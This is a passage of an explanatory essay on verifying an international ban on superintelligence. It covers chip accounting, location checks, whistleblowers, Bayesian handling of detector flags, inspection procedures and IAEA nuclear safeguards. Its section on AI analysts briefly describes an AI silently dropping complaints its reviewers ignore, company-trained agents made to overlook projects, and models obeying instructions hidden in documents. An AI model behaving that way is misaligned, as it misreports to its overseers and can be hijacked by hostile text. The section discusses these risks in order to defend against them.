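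A treaty might work better against chip smuggling than export controls do. China's government has little reason to help enforce an American rule meant to hold China back, but under a treaty it would have agreed to count the same chips and would want the United States to do the same. Its cooperation would help against private smugglers, but not if the government itself was their customer.

Legal sales add to a country's stock of chips, and a few thousand can more easily go missing from a larger stock. But a legal sale leaves an invoice and a delivery address, which makes those chips much easier to count than smuggled ones. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories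 could produce until 2028 or 2029.

China's own chips never pass through a foreign port, so customs records can't be used to find them. China has made relatively few so far, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei's chips would provide about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. If smuggling added ten times Huawei's projected memory, that share would rise to only about 11 percent.

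The chip market is so large that a small share of it could still be enough to violate a ban. The Horinger site has enough computing for 81 clusters of 1,000 H100s. Counting chips reliably would therefore require inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and probably in memory factories too, to check whether the number of finished chips matched the memory used in them. The Chinese government would presumably ask for the same access to American suppliers.

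### Checking where a chip is

A verifier could check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message from a server. The chip signs the reply with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds of sending its message, the signal can't have travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore and not in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light.

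The method's weak point is the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server, and that device would answer for the real chip while it worked elsewhere. They expect chips to need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method. Someone would also have to install an extra processor on each older chip.

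Inspectors have to visit any chip that stops responding to location checks, because it may be broken, switched off or stolen. The responses also don't show what a chip is doing. Location checks are useful mainly for narrowing inspections to a few places, and they would catch a careless smuggler quickly. American senators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on chips covered by export controls. The bill was meant for chips sold abroad, but a treaty between rivals would also have to cover chips at home.

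### People who know

A secret AI project needs people to build the data centre, run it and train the model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many others who might notice a secret project, such as electricians and suppliers.

The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 percent. For a team of 20, it is 18 percent. If careful vetting cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the figure for 287 people would fall to 25 percent. These figures are probably too high for a police state, because people's decisions wouldn't be independent and one arrest could frighten everyone else.

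A forbidden project might also need fewer people than those lists suggest. It could copy published methods instead of inventing new ones, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is much smaller than today's frontier runs. Baker and colleagues add that AI could do much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could reveal the project.

Whistleblowers could reveal violations of any size, including those too small for satellites to detect. They can also be wrong or have a grudge against an employer, so inspectors would need to check what they say. Money encourages them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards.

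Existing legal protection for AI workers is narrower than a treaty would need. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It doesn't cover an engineer who tells a foreign inspector about a secret government project, and in most countries that engineer could go to prison for revealing state secrets. Governments would have to make such reports legal in the treaty itself, and even then an engineer might reasonably doubt that governments would keep that promise.

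Inspectors could interview staff without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could question people separately and compare their accounts of which projects they worked on, who their managers were and when machines were out of service. People who invent a story tend to contradict each other on details they didn't rehearse. Regular in-person meetings would also give a potential whistleblower a chance to speak without making a suspicious call. But honest people also forget things and contradict each other, and a violator can keep the few people who know about the violation away from inspectors.

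National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission by recruiting informants, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues think countries with weak agencies could rely to some extent on stronger ones, since the United States would have every reason to expose Chinese cheating and vice versa. But a government accused on secret evidence can deny the accusation, and other countries may have no way to check whether it is true.

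### Research that leaves few traces

A ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. A few people can work out a better training method and test it on a cluster too small to require registration under MIRI's draft. Satellites wouldn't detect the experiment, and neither would chip accounting, because the chips would be legal. The draft therefore relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

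Scientists can also reveal secret research when they stop publishing. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. American and British journals had almost stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and the field's leading physicists no longer appeared in them. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

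He was right, and he had worked it out using only a library. His success depended on knowing the field well enough to notice who was missing, and on a sudden change from frequent publication to silence. The silence could have had an innocent explanation, because the war had also moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. He also couldn't tell from it where the project was or how far it had got. By the time he wrote, the silence had lasted almost two years, and Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on plans for a bomb.

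The same method would be harder to use on AI. Many companies already keep their best training methods secret for commercial reasons, so a lack of publications is normal. A ban on publishing such research would make this even harder, because scientists who obeyed the ban would stop publishing on the subject, just like those who joined a secret project.

What researchers did next might show whether they had left the field or begun working in secret. Someone who had really left would probably have a new employer, new colleagues and papers on something else. If thirty experts in training methods all moved to the same city and none of them had a public job, a verifier would have reason to ask why. Job advertisements, conference attendance and visas could show similar patterns. This method could perhaps reveal a group as small as a dozen prominent people, but it would miss a dozen unknown graduates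 because nobody would notice their absence. It could also raise false alarms, since start-ups hire quietly and people leave science to raise children or because they are ill.

Spending can provide another clue. A laboratory that claims to study weather forecasting but pays the salaries of top language-model engineers would be suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's accounts add up and whether its stated work is plausible for that organisation. They treat these checks as supplementary because a cheater can forge documents. Intelligence services also keep their budgets secret, so a small research team inside one would be hard to detect from its spending.

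### Privacy and scientific freedom

Looking for forbidden research intrudes on individuals more than counting chips does, since chip counts mostly affect companies. To spot the thirty missing experts, somebody has to keep records of where scientists work, what they publish, whom they meet and perhaps where they travel. A government could use the same records to watch dissidents or to stop talented people from emigrating. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification without restraint could expose private information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They also decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable, because governments could easily abuse them.

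Investigations can harm innocent scientists even in a democracy. In 2018, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it investigated many academics with links to China. Officers arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in 2022 after critics said it had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent. If a treaty required investigators to look for suspicious careers in AI, the same thing could easily happen again, since many of the field's researchers were born in China and work in the United States.

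Scientists would also change their behaviour to avoid suspicion. Someone with a legal idea for making medical models cheaper to train might drop it because an official could classify it as forbidden, and few people would learn what had been lost. Scientists would be less open about their work too, which would make verification harder. Flyorov could draw his conclusion because physicists had previously published freely.

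Verifiers could limit the damage by agreeing on narrow interview questions, keeping personal records only briefly and requiring separate evidence before they investigate an individual. They could also confine routine interviews to people who have worked on large training runs. That would spare most scientists, but it would miss a newcomer who has a better algorithm but only sixteen chips.

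## From suspicious pattern to proven violation

Even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent sites, because a ban that people largely obey leaves very few guilty ones to find. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites, one of which is running a forbidden project. Its detector flags a guilty site 95 percent of the time and an innocent one 1 percent of the time. On average, it would flag about ten of the 999 innocent sites, and it would very probably flag the guilty one too. The chance that any particular flagged site is guilty is then

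0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9%.

This figure is the chance that a flagged site is guilty, which is what the verifier needs to know. It is easy to confuse with the detector's 95 percent, which is the chance that a guilty site is flagged. The chance of guilt also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored activities that are violations, which here is one in 1,000.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would have the same problem. If only one window in 1,000 came from banned training, about 3 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 97 percent in their experiment.

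### Adding a second sign

A verifier can combine pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the site is cheating than if it is not. In the example, the odds of cheating start at 1 to 999. A flag is 95 times more likely at a cheating site (95 percent against 1 percent), so it raises the odds to 95 to 999, or about 0.095. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is again about 9 percent.

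Suppose the verifier also finds that the site's owner has bought chips it can't account for, and suppose this is 20 times more likely if there is cheating than if there isn't. If the two signs are independent, the odds of cheating rise to about 1.9 and the probability to about 66 percent. A third independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 97 percent.

Requiring a second sign also misses some violators. If 80 percent of guilty sites and 4 percent of innocent ones show it, the verifier would drop nearly all the innocent sites it had flagged, but its chance of catching the violator would fall from 95 to 76 percent. A flagged site without the second sign would still be about 2 percent likely to be guilty, nearly 20 times the average, so the verifier should keep watching it.

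### What breaks the calculation

The base rate is the least certain number in the example, since nobody has a record of past violations to take it from. It makes a big difference:

| Base rate | Chance of guilt after the flag | After the flag and the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 16% |

Two governments could therefore examine the same evidence and disagree in good faith. An official who expects the other side to cheat starts in the top row and considers the case proven, while the accused government starts in the bottom row. An inspectorate could avoid some of this disagreement by reporting how strongly the evidence points to cheating and letting each government use its own starting odds.

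Multiplying likelihood ratios is also wrong if the signs share a cause. A company with a popular new product might buy a lot of chips and also run them in an unfamiliar way, which could set off the detector. If 40 percent of the innocent sites that the detector flags also show the second sign, instead of 4 percent, that sign is only twice as likely at a cheating site, and the chance of guilt falls from 66 percent to 16 percent. Power readings and thermal images are especially likely to overlap because both depend on how much electricity a building uses. An engineer's report would usually be more independent, unless the engineer became suspicious only after hearing that inspectors were interested in the site.

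A violator can also adapt to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari's hardest disguises cut their classifier's detection rate to 43 percent. In the example, that rate would make a flag somewhat weaker evidence of guilt and a clean result much weaker evidence of innocence. A clean result would cut the odds of guilt by a factor of less than 2, compared with about 20 at 95 percent detection.

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If a verifier would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, its chance of catching such a cheater is close to 30 percent. They admit this is a simplification, because one route may cost more than another and a cheater could split a violation between several.

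Finally, legitimate work may change faster than the detector's training data. If a new way of serving customers raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent, the verifier would flag about 50 innocent sites, and a flagged site would be only about 2 percent likely to be guilty. Detectors can also do badly on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on a single consumer chip, it was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre chips, whereas training on one data-centre chip and testing on another consistently gave more than 90 percent accuracy.

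### Learning from violations that nobody has seen

Rahman and Tajdari used supervised classification, which learns from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues, whose work they cite, used anomaly detection on more than 30 AI models. An anomaly detector needs no labelled violations because it learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags departures from it.

Anomaly detection can catch a trick that inspectors haven't anticipated, but it also flags harmless oddities, such as a broken cooling fan or a customer's unusual computing job. False alarms would probably be most common at frontier laboratories, where staff are always trying something new. Anomaly detection can also miss a site that was already cheating when monitoring began, since the cheating would be part of the baseline. Regular retraining helps the detector adjust to changes in legitimate work, but a patient violator could change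 its behaviour gradually so that retraining adds the violation to the baseline.

Supervised classification is better at recognising violations like those it was trained on. But even after a ban began, verifiers could train it only on violations they had caught, and those would tend to be the careless ones. Data on chip smuggling already has this problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, in indictments and investigative reporting, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000. A detector trained on the documented cases would learn to recognise smugglers like those who were noticed, but perhaps few of the others.

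Researchers can make up some of the shortage by staging violations, as Rahman and Tajdari did with their disguises. Under a treaty, a friendly government could let engineers attempt mock violations at one of its data centres without warning the inspectors. If the inspectors caught 59 out of 59, they could be 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 95 percent of violations of the same kind. They would still know little about how well they would detect other kinds.

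A sensible verifier would use the classifier to find known ways of cheating and the anomaly detector to help decide where people should look next, but neither can prove that anyone has broken a treaty.

### Five steps from flag to finding

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on what it plans to do. If questioning an innocent operator does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a guilty one does 50, questioning is worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. If punishing an innocent country did as much harm as ignoring a guilty one, punishment would require a chance above 50 percent. A 9 percent chance of guilt at a site would therefore justify questions but not sanctions.

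Misjudging a suspicious pattern could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. A government that acted on a single flag like the one in the example would attack an innocent site about ten times out of eleven.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines a more careful procedure for an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, an inspection in which the host can shield secrets unrelated to the agreement. The two governments would agree in advance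 on what counts as a significant breach and what should follow.

A full procedure for a ban might look like this:

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | How an innocent party clears itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Software, at a threshold both governments have approved | One unusual reading or pattern | It needs to do nothing, and the flag stays confidential |
| Analyst review | Analysts from more than one country | A second sign that doesn't share the first one's cause | Its earlier declarations may already explain the pattern |
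| Request for explanation | The head of the secretariat | Written reasons why the obvious innocent explanations don't fit | It supplies logs and invoices, or lets the secretariat repeat a disputed job |
| Managed inspection | A panel that the accused government can't block alone | An explanation that is missing or contradicts the records | It shows inspectors the chips and lets them question staff |
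| Formal finding | The treaty's governing council, on the panel's report | Physical evidence or records that rule out the explanations offered | It sees the evidence, calls its own experts and can appeal |

A treaty between great powers would most easily fail at the fourth step. If the United States and China could each veto an inspection, neither would ever have to admit inspectors to a site where it was cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting any one country request an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But a good rule doesn't guarantee that governments will dare to use it, and no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

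Governments might also limit the number of inspections. During talks on banning all nuclear tests, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and Daley sees both as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

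A quota would matter just as much for AI. If the detector in the example scored all 1,000 sites every month, it would raise about 120 false alarms a year. Requiring the second sign would cut these to about five, so three inspections would be too few and seven would be just about enough. A cheater could try to use up the quota by making its innocent sites look suspicious. To prevent this, inspections that found nothing would have to count only partly against the quota, or the secretariat would have to keep a few inspections in reserve.

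An innocent party can't prove that it has no secret project anywhere, but it can usually answer a specific accusation by showing where its known chips are and what they did. Disputed records could go to a data centre that both sides have verified. Harack and colleagues propose using such a data centre for calculations that don't reveal the data.

Honest operators also lose records when a disk fails or somebody installs the wrong software, so missing records should lead to an inspection, not a finding of guilt. A refusal to admit inspectors deserves similar treatment. If 90 percent of guilty governments would refuse, but 30 percent of innocent ones would too, to protect unrelated secrets, a refusal would raise a 66 percent chance of guilt to 85 percent. That would justify more pressure, but it would be weak evidence for severe punishment.

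Proving a violation also requires identifying who was responsible. Baker and colleagues list attribution and ambiguous findings among the challenges for verification, and think both may be manageable. A hidden cluster could belong to a ministry, or to a company that deceived its own government. A government that promptly opened the site and prosecuted the company would have a good case that it had met its treaty obligations.

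### When the analyst is an AI

AI could help most in the early steps, when there is so much material that human analysts could read only a sample. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to read through huge amounts of company data and flag possible violations for further review. An AI could go through every invoice and engineering message, in several languages, and notice that an odd purchase in one file came a week before an odd power reading in another.

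An AI that screened documents would still be subject to base rates. If it read a million documents and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would have to check 1,000 innocent documents to find the few that mattered. A second AI could check the first one's results, but if both were copies of the same model, they would probably make many of the same mistakes. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than the formula for independent signs suggests.

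Intelligence agencies already face a version of this problem. An article in Lawfare argues that they are starting to use AI to help turn information into judgement, and that they must check both that a model is accurate and that it is doing the job they think it is. For example, an AI might learn that its reviewers never follow up complaints about an allied country, and stop passing those complaints on. Such cases are rare, so its overall accuracy would hardly change.

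A violator could also manipulate the AI. AI Frontiers' proposal includes using a company's own AI agents to investigate it, but the company could have trained them to ignore certain projects. Outside models would be safer, but the two governments would have to agree on whose models to trust. Even a model without such training might follow instructions that someone had hidden in the documents it was reading.

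In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, expects AI to make technical intelligence cheap to collect but also to flood the world with disinformation and noise. A cheater could forge thousands of plausible invoices or send inspectors a stream of false tips about its rivals. Mulligan concludes that human sources will become more important. This seems right for a ban too, because an inspector can meet an informant and ask questions that a forger hasn't prepared for.

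Better analysis could also make governments less willing to share records. Daley warns that as AI improves at spotting violations, it also improves at working out unrelated secrets from the same data.

Some of these errors are fairly easy to test for. Inspectors could hide mock violations among the real documents and count how many the AI finds. They could also reread a random sample of the documents it cleared. The AI should point people to evidence they can examine themselves, and people should decide on any action beyond the automated flag. Otherwise a country could be punished because of a score that nobody can explain to it.

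### Published estimates of catching a secret project

Nobody has measured how often a verifier would catch a violator of a superintelligence ban. Chip smuggling is the nearest real comparison. By Epoch AI's median estimate, documented cases cover about 45 percent of the chips diverted to China. But its 90 percent interval for the true total is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the documented share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. These figures don't show how quickly investigators noticed the smuggling, or whether they could have found the projects that used the chips.

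The best-known forecast comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centres. *AI 2040* calls this plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing, with 80 percent confidence, "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation".

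This range estimates how much a cheater could hide, not the chance of catching one, and it assumes that both governments act competently. Weaker evidence might turn up sooner, and under a graded procedure it would be enough to start asking questions. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and it still has "substantial uncertainty", so the range is best read as informed judgement.

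Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) states the group's figures more confidently, saying that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author contributed to the plan, so this isn't an independent check. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. A country could still leave some of those data centres out of its declaration.

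These figures would be much less reassuring under a strict ban. According to the same comment, the median estimate of a secret project's computing was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the speeds used earlier for H100s, that many chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. A hidden project falls behind under Plan A because the declared projects keep advancing for years with far more computing, but a ban stops those projects, so the hidden one doesn't need to hurry.

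In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a model with assumed values to estimate how much monitoring would deter a country from secretly advancing during a pause. In his example, the country starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up. To deter it, monitoring would need at least about a 32 percent chance of detecting the violation within those 12 months, or an average delay of no more than about 31 months. These figures are requirements for deterrence under his assumptions, not predictions of what inspectors would achieve. By the simpler formula for deterrence, a 32 percent chance is enough only if the country would lose about twice as much if caught as it would gain by succeeding.

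*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking a ban on research and ranks them by informal assessments of their benefits and drawbacks, not by measured success.

Gan's most useful result is that a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. He assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster. A project that starts after two years would need 5.74 months instead of 12. To keep the same 32 percent chance of detecting it in time, inspectors would have to cut their average detection delay from 31 months to about 15. Better monitoring costs more, and in his example the agreement stops being worth its cost to both countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

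The steps between a flag and a formal finding use up some of the time a country has to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement needs at least 6.89 months to remain for a response. If review, explanations and an inspection took three months, a secret project would have to take at least nearly ten months to catch up. By his figures, such a project would take less time than that from about eight months into the pause. Governments could save time by agreeing on deadlines in advance and by letting inspectors freeze a suspicious cluster while the accused party prepares its reply.

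## Nuclear safeguards compared

The closest precedent for a verified ban on superintelligence is the system for checking that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without such weapons promised never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna organisation that reports to the United Nations, checks whether they keep this promise, using methods known as nuclear safeguards. These safeguards have worked well at sites the agency knew about but badly at finding secret ones, a weakness shared by plans for verifying an AI ban.

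### How the agency follows nuclear material

Inspectors mostly track uranium and plutonium instead of looking for bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both metals are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to trace.

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons need the same materials. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share with fast-spinning centrifuges, which an operator can rearrange to make bomb material instead of reactor fuel. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and reprocessing plants can separate it from the used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore has to allow the equipment and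 check how people use it.

The basic arrangement is a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, which works roughly like this:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, including their floor plans. Inspectors compare the buildings with the plans during and after construction.
2. Operators record all the material that enters and leaves, and the country reports the totals.
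3. Inspectors visit to check the records. They measure many containers roughly, in case someone has emptied one, and a random few precisely, in case someone has taken a little from each.
4. Between visits, seals that show tampering and the agency's own cameras reveal whether anyone has touched stored material. If nobody has, the last count is still good.
5. If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, repeats its measurements or requests wider access. It can report a serious case to the UN Security Council.

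Inspectors can also wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for specks of uranium or plutonium. This method, called environmental sampling, can expose work done in a room long before the visit.

The basic agreement gives inspectors very little power to investigate undeclared sites. A second agreement, the Additional Protocol, has filled much of this gap since 1997. A country that accepts it must also report things like uranium mines, centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country.

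The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers a country's whole nuclear industry instead of one building at a time, an approach it calls the state-level concept. Its analysts work out "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which the country could get enough material for a bomb. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, a country takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts assess what is technically possible and don't judge what the government intends. The agency uses their analysis to help decide where to look most closely. If a country seems to have no reprocessing plant, for instance, inspectors may spend less time on its nuclear waste and more on its enrichment plants.

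Even with these powers, the agency often can't rule out secret work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries had both agreements in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for the material they had declared.

### A bomb's worth, and how soon to notice

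The agency has to decide how small a theft it should be able to detect, and how quickly. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Timely detection means noticing that the material has gone before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The agency bases its deadlines on conversion time, which is how long it would take to make the material into metal bomb components if all the equipment were ready. These are the IAEA's figures:

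| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | As for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

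Inspectors usually verify nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on its type. Baker gives a target of 90 to 95 percent for the probability of detecting diversion of the most sensitive types. Plutonium metal can be converted into bomb components in less than a month, so a country could in principle divert some just after one inspection and have the components before the next. Inspections at random times reduce this risk.

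The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the figures to 1977, when the agency's advisers offered them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Some critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity, which for plutonium would be 1 to 4 kilograms.

### A material balance at a large plant

At the end of each accounting period, the operator measures all the material in the plant and compares it with the records. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

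MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock.

Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) says that Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, then nearly complete, would separate up to 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If a plant of that size starts the year with 500 kilograms, takes in 8,000 and sends out 7,900, including waste, its records imply that 600 kilograms should remain. If the operator measures only 560, the missing 40 kilograms would be five significant quantities.

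An apparent loss does not necessarily mean that anyone has stolen plutonium. The plutonium in a plant like this is mostly dissolved in acid and spread through tanks and pipes, so all the measurements contain errors. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 percent when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its accounts, which would be 80 kilograms at this plant. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they would produce an apparent loss of 40 kilograms or more in about 31 percent of years without any theft.

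The agency could decide to investigate only when more than 132 kilograms are missing, which would limit false alarms to 5 percent of years. But if someone stole 8 kilograms, the chance of an investigation would rise only from 5 to 6 percent. The chance would reach 95 percent only if the thief took about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

Closing the accounts more often makes a quick theft easier to detect. With a 1 percent error on each month's plutonium, the standard error would fall to 6.7 kilograms, and a theft of 8 kilograms within one month would set off an alarm about 33 percent of the time. But if each month had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46 percent. A thief could also take 1 kilogram a month, which is well within the measurement error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF".

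Plutonium also went missing on paper at Japan's older plant in Tokai. In January 2003, government scientists said the plant should have extracted 206 kilograms more plutonium than it had since 1977, enough for about 25 bombs. The Japan Times' *tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the science ministry later cut the figure to 59 kilograms, blamed a calculation error and ruled out theft. The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes, so the revised gap was less than 1 percent of its output but still more than seven significant quantities. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. It had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the plant's liquid waste, and expected the corrected amounts to match its own data.

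Accounting alone therefore can't safeguard a large plant. A camera at an exit can show someone carrying out a shielded container even if nobody knows to the nearest 80 kilograms how much plutonium is in the tanks. Seals and the approved floor plan limit the routes a thief could take. Some critics consider even these measures inadequate. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that governments should forbid such plants unless they can be highly confident of detecting any significant diversion. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would mean closing data centres that inspectors can't monitor well enough.

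### Five secret programmes

Iraq had accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre. During the 1980s it also worked secretly on enriching uranium, partly, as Baker points out, in buildings next to the declared ones. The inspectors had almost no authority to look there. European companies had sold Iraq much of the equipment, but Western governments did not recognise the pattern in these purchases and missed most of the sites. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, by which time Iraq had come close to making a bomb.

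In North Korea, inspectors were the first to notice a problem. The country said in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors tested this claim with samples. Some of the plutonium in used fuel is plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium every 14.35 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation took place. After one year, about 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has become americium, and after three years about 13 percent. The samples pointed to several dates, although a single operation should have left only one.

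The inspectors found this inconsistency within months of their first visit. But North Korea had delayed inspections for more than six years after joining the treaty in 1985, so the secret reprocessing was already over. American satellite images then showed two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine them, and later diplomacy failed to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

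An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, while it was under construction. Inspectors first visited the following February. The rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material, so building it in secret was not in itself a violation. But Iran had also violated its safeguards obligations by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran. Environmental samples contained highly enriched uranium that Iran said it had never made. The agency later traced most of those particles to second-hand parts from Pakistan, so even physical traces can mislead inspectors who don't know where the equipment has been.

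Libya bought centrifuge parts from the same smuggling network for several years without the agency noticing. American and British intelligence had infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying thousands of parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme that December and only then told the agency about it.

Spies also detected Syria's secret reactor, which looked like an ordinary industrial block from above. Israel destroyed the building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, the United States told the agency about it in April 2008, and inspectors found uranium particles at the site that June. The inspectors did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

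Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought a large amount of barite, a dense mineral used to shield people from radiation. According to the inspectors' report, which Baker quotes, Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The contradiction was useful evidence once inspectors knew about the building, but it would have been hard to spot in a country's ordinary trade beforehand.

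Inspectors were first to see the decisive sign in only one of the five cases, and they saw it at a declared site. They played an active part in the other four, but they learned where to look through a war, an exile group or foreign intelligence. Baker also finds that no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. That is probably a success for the inspectors, because it suggests that governments expected to be caught there and chose to cheat elsewhere.

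Most of these programmes moved slowly enough for late detection to be useful. No country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea acquired them only after announcing its withdrawal.

### Iran since the 2025 strikes

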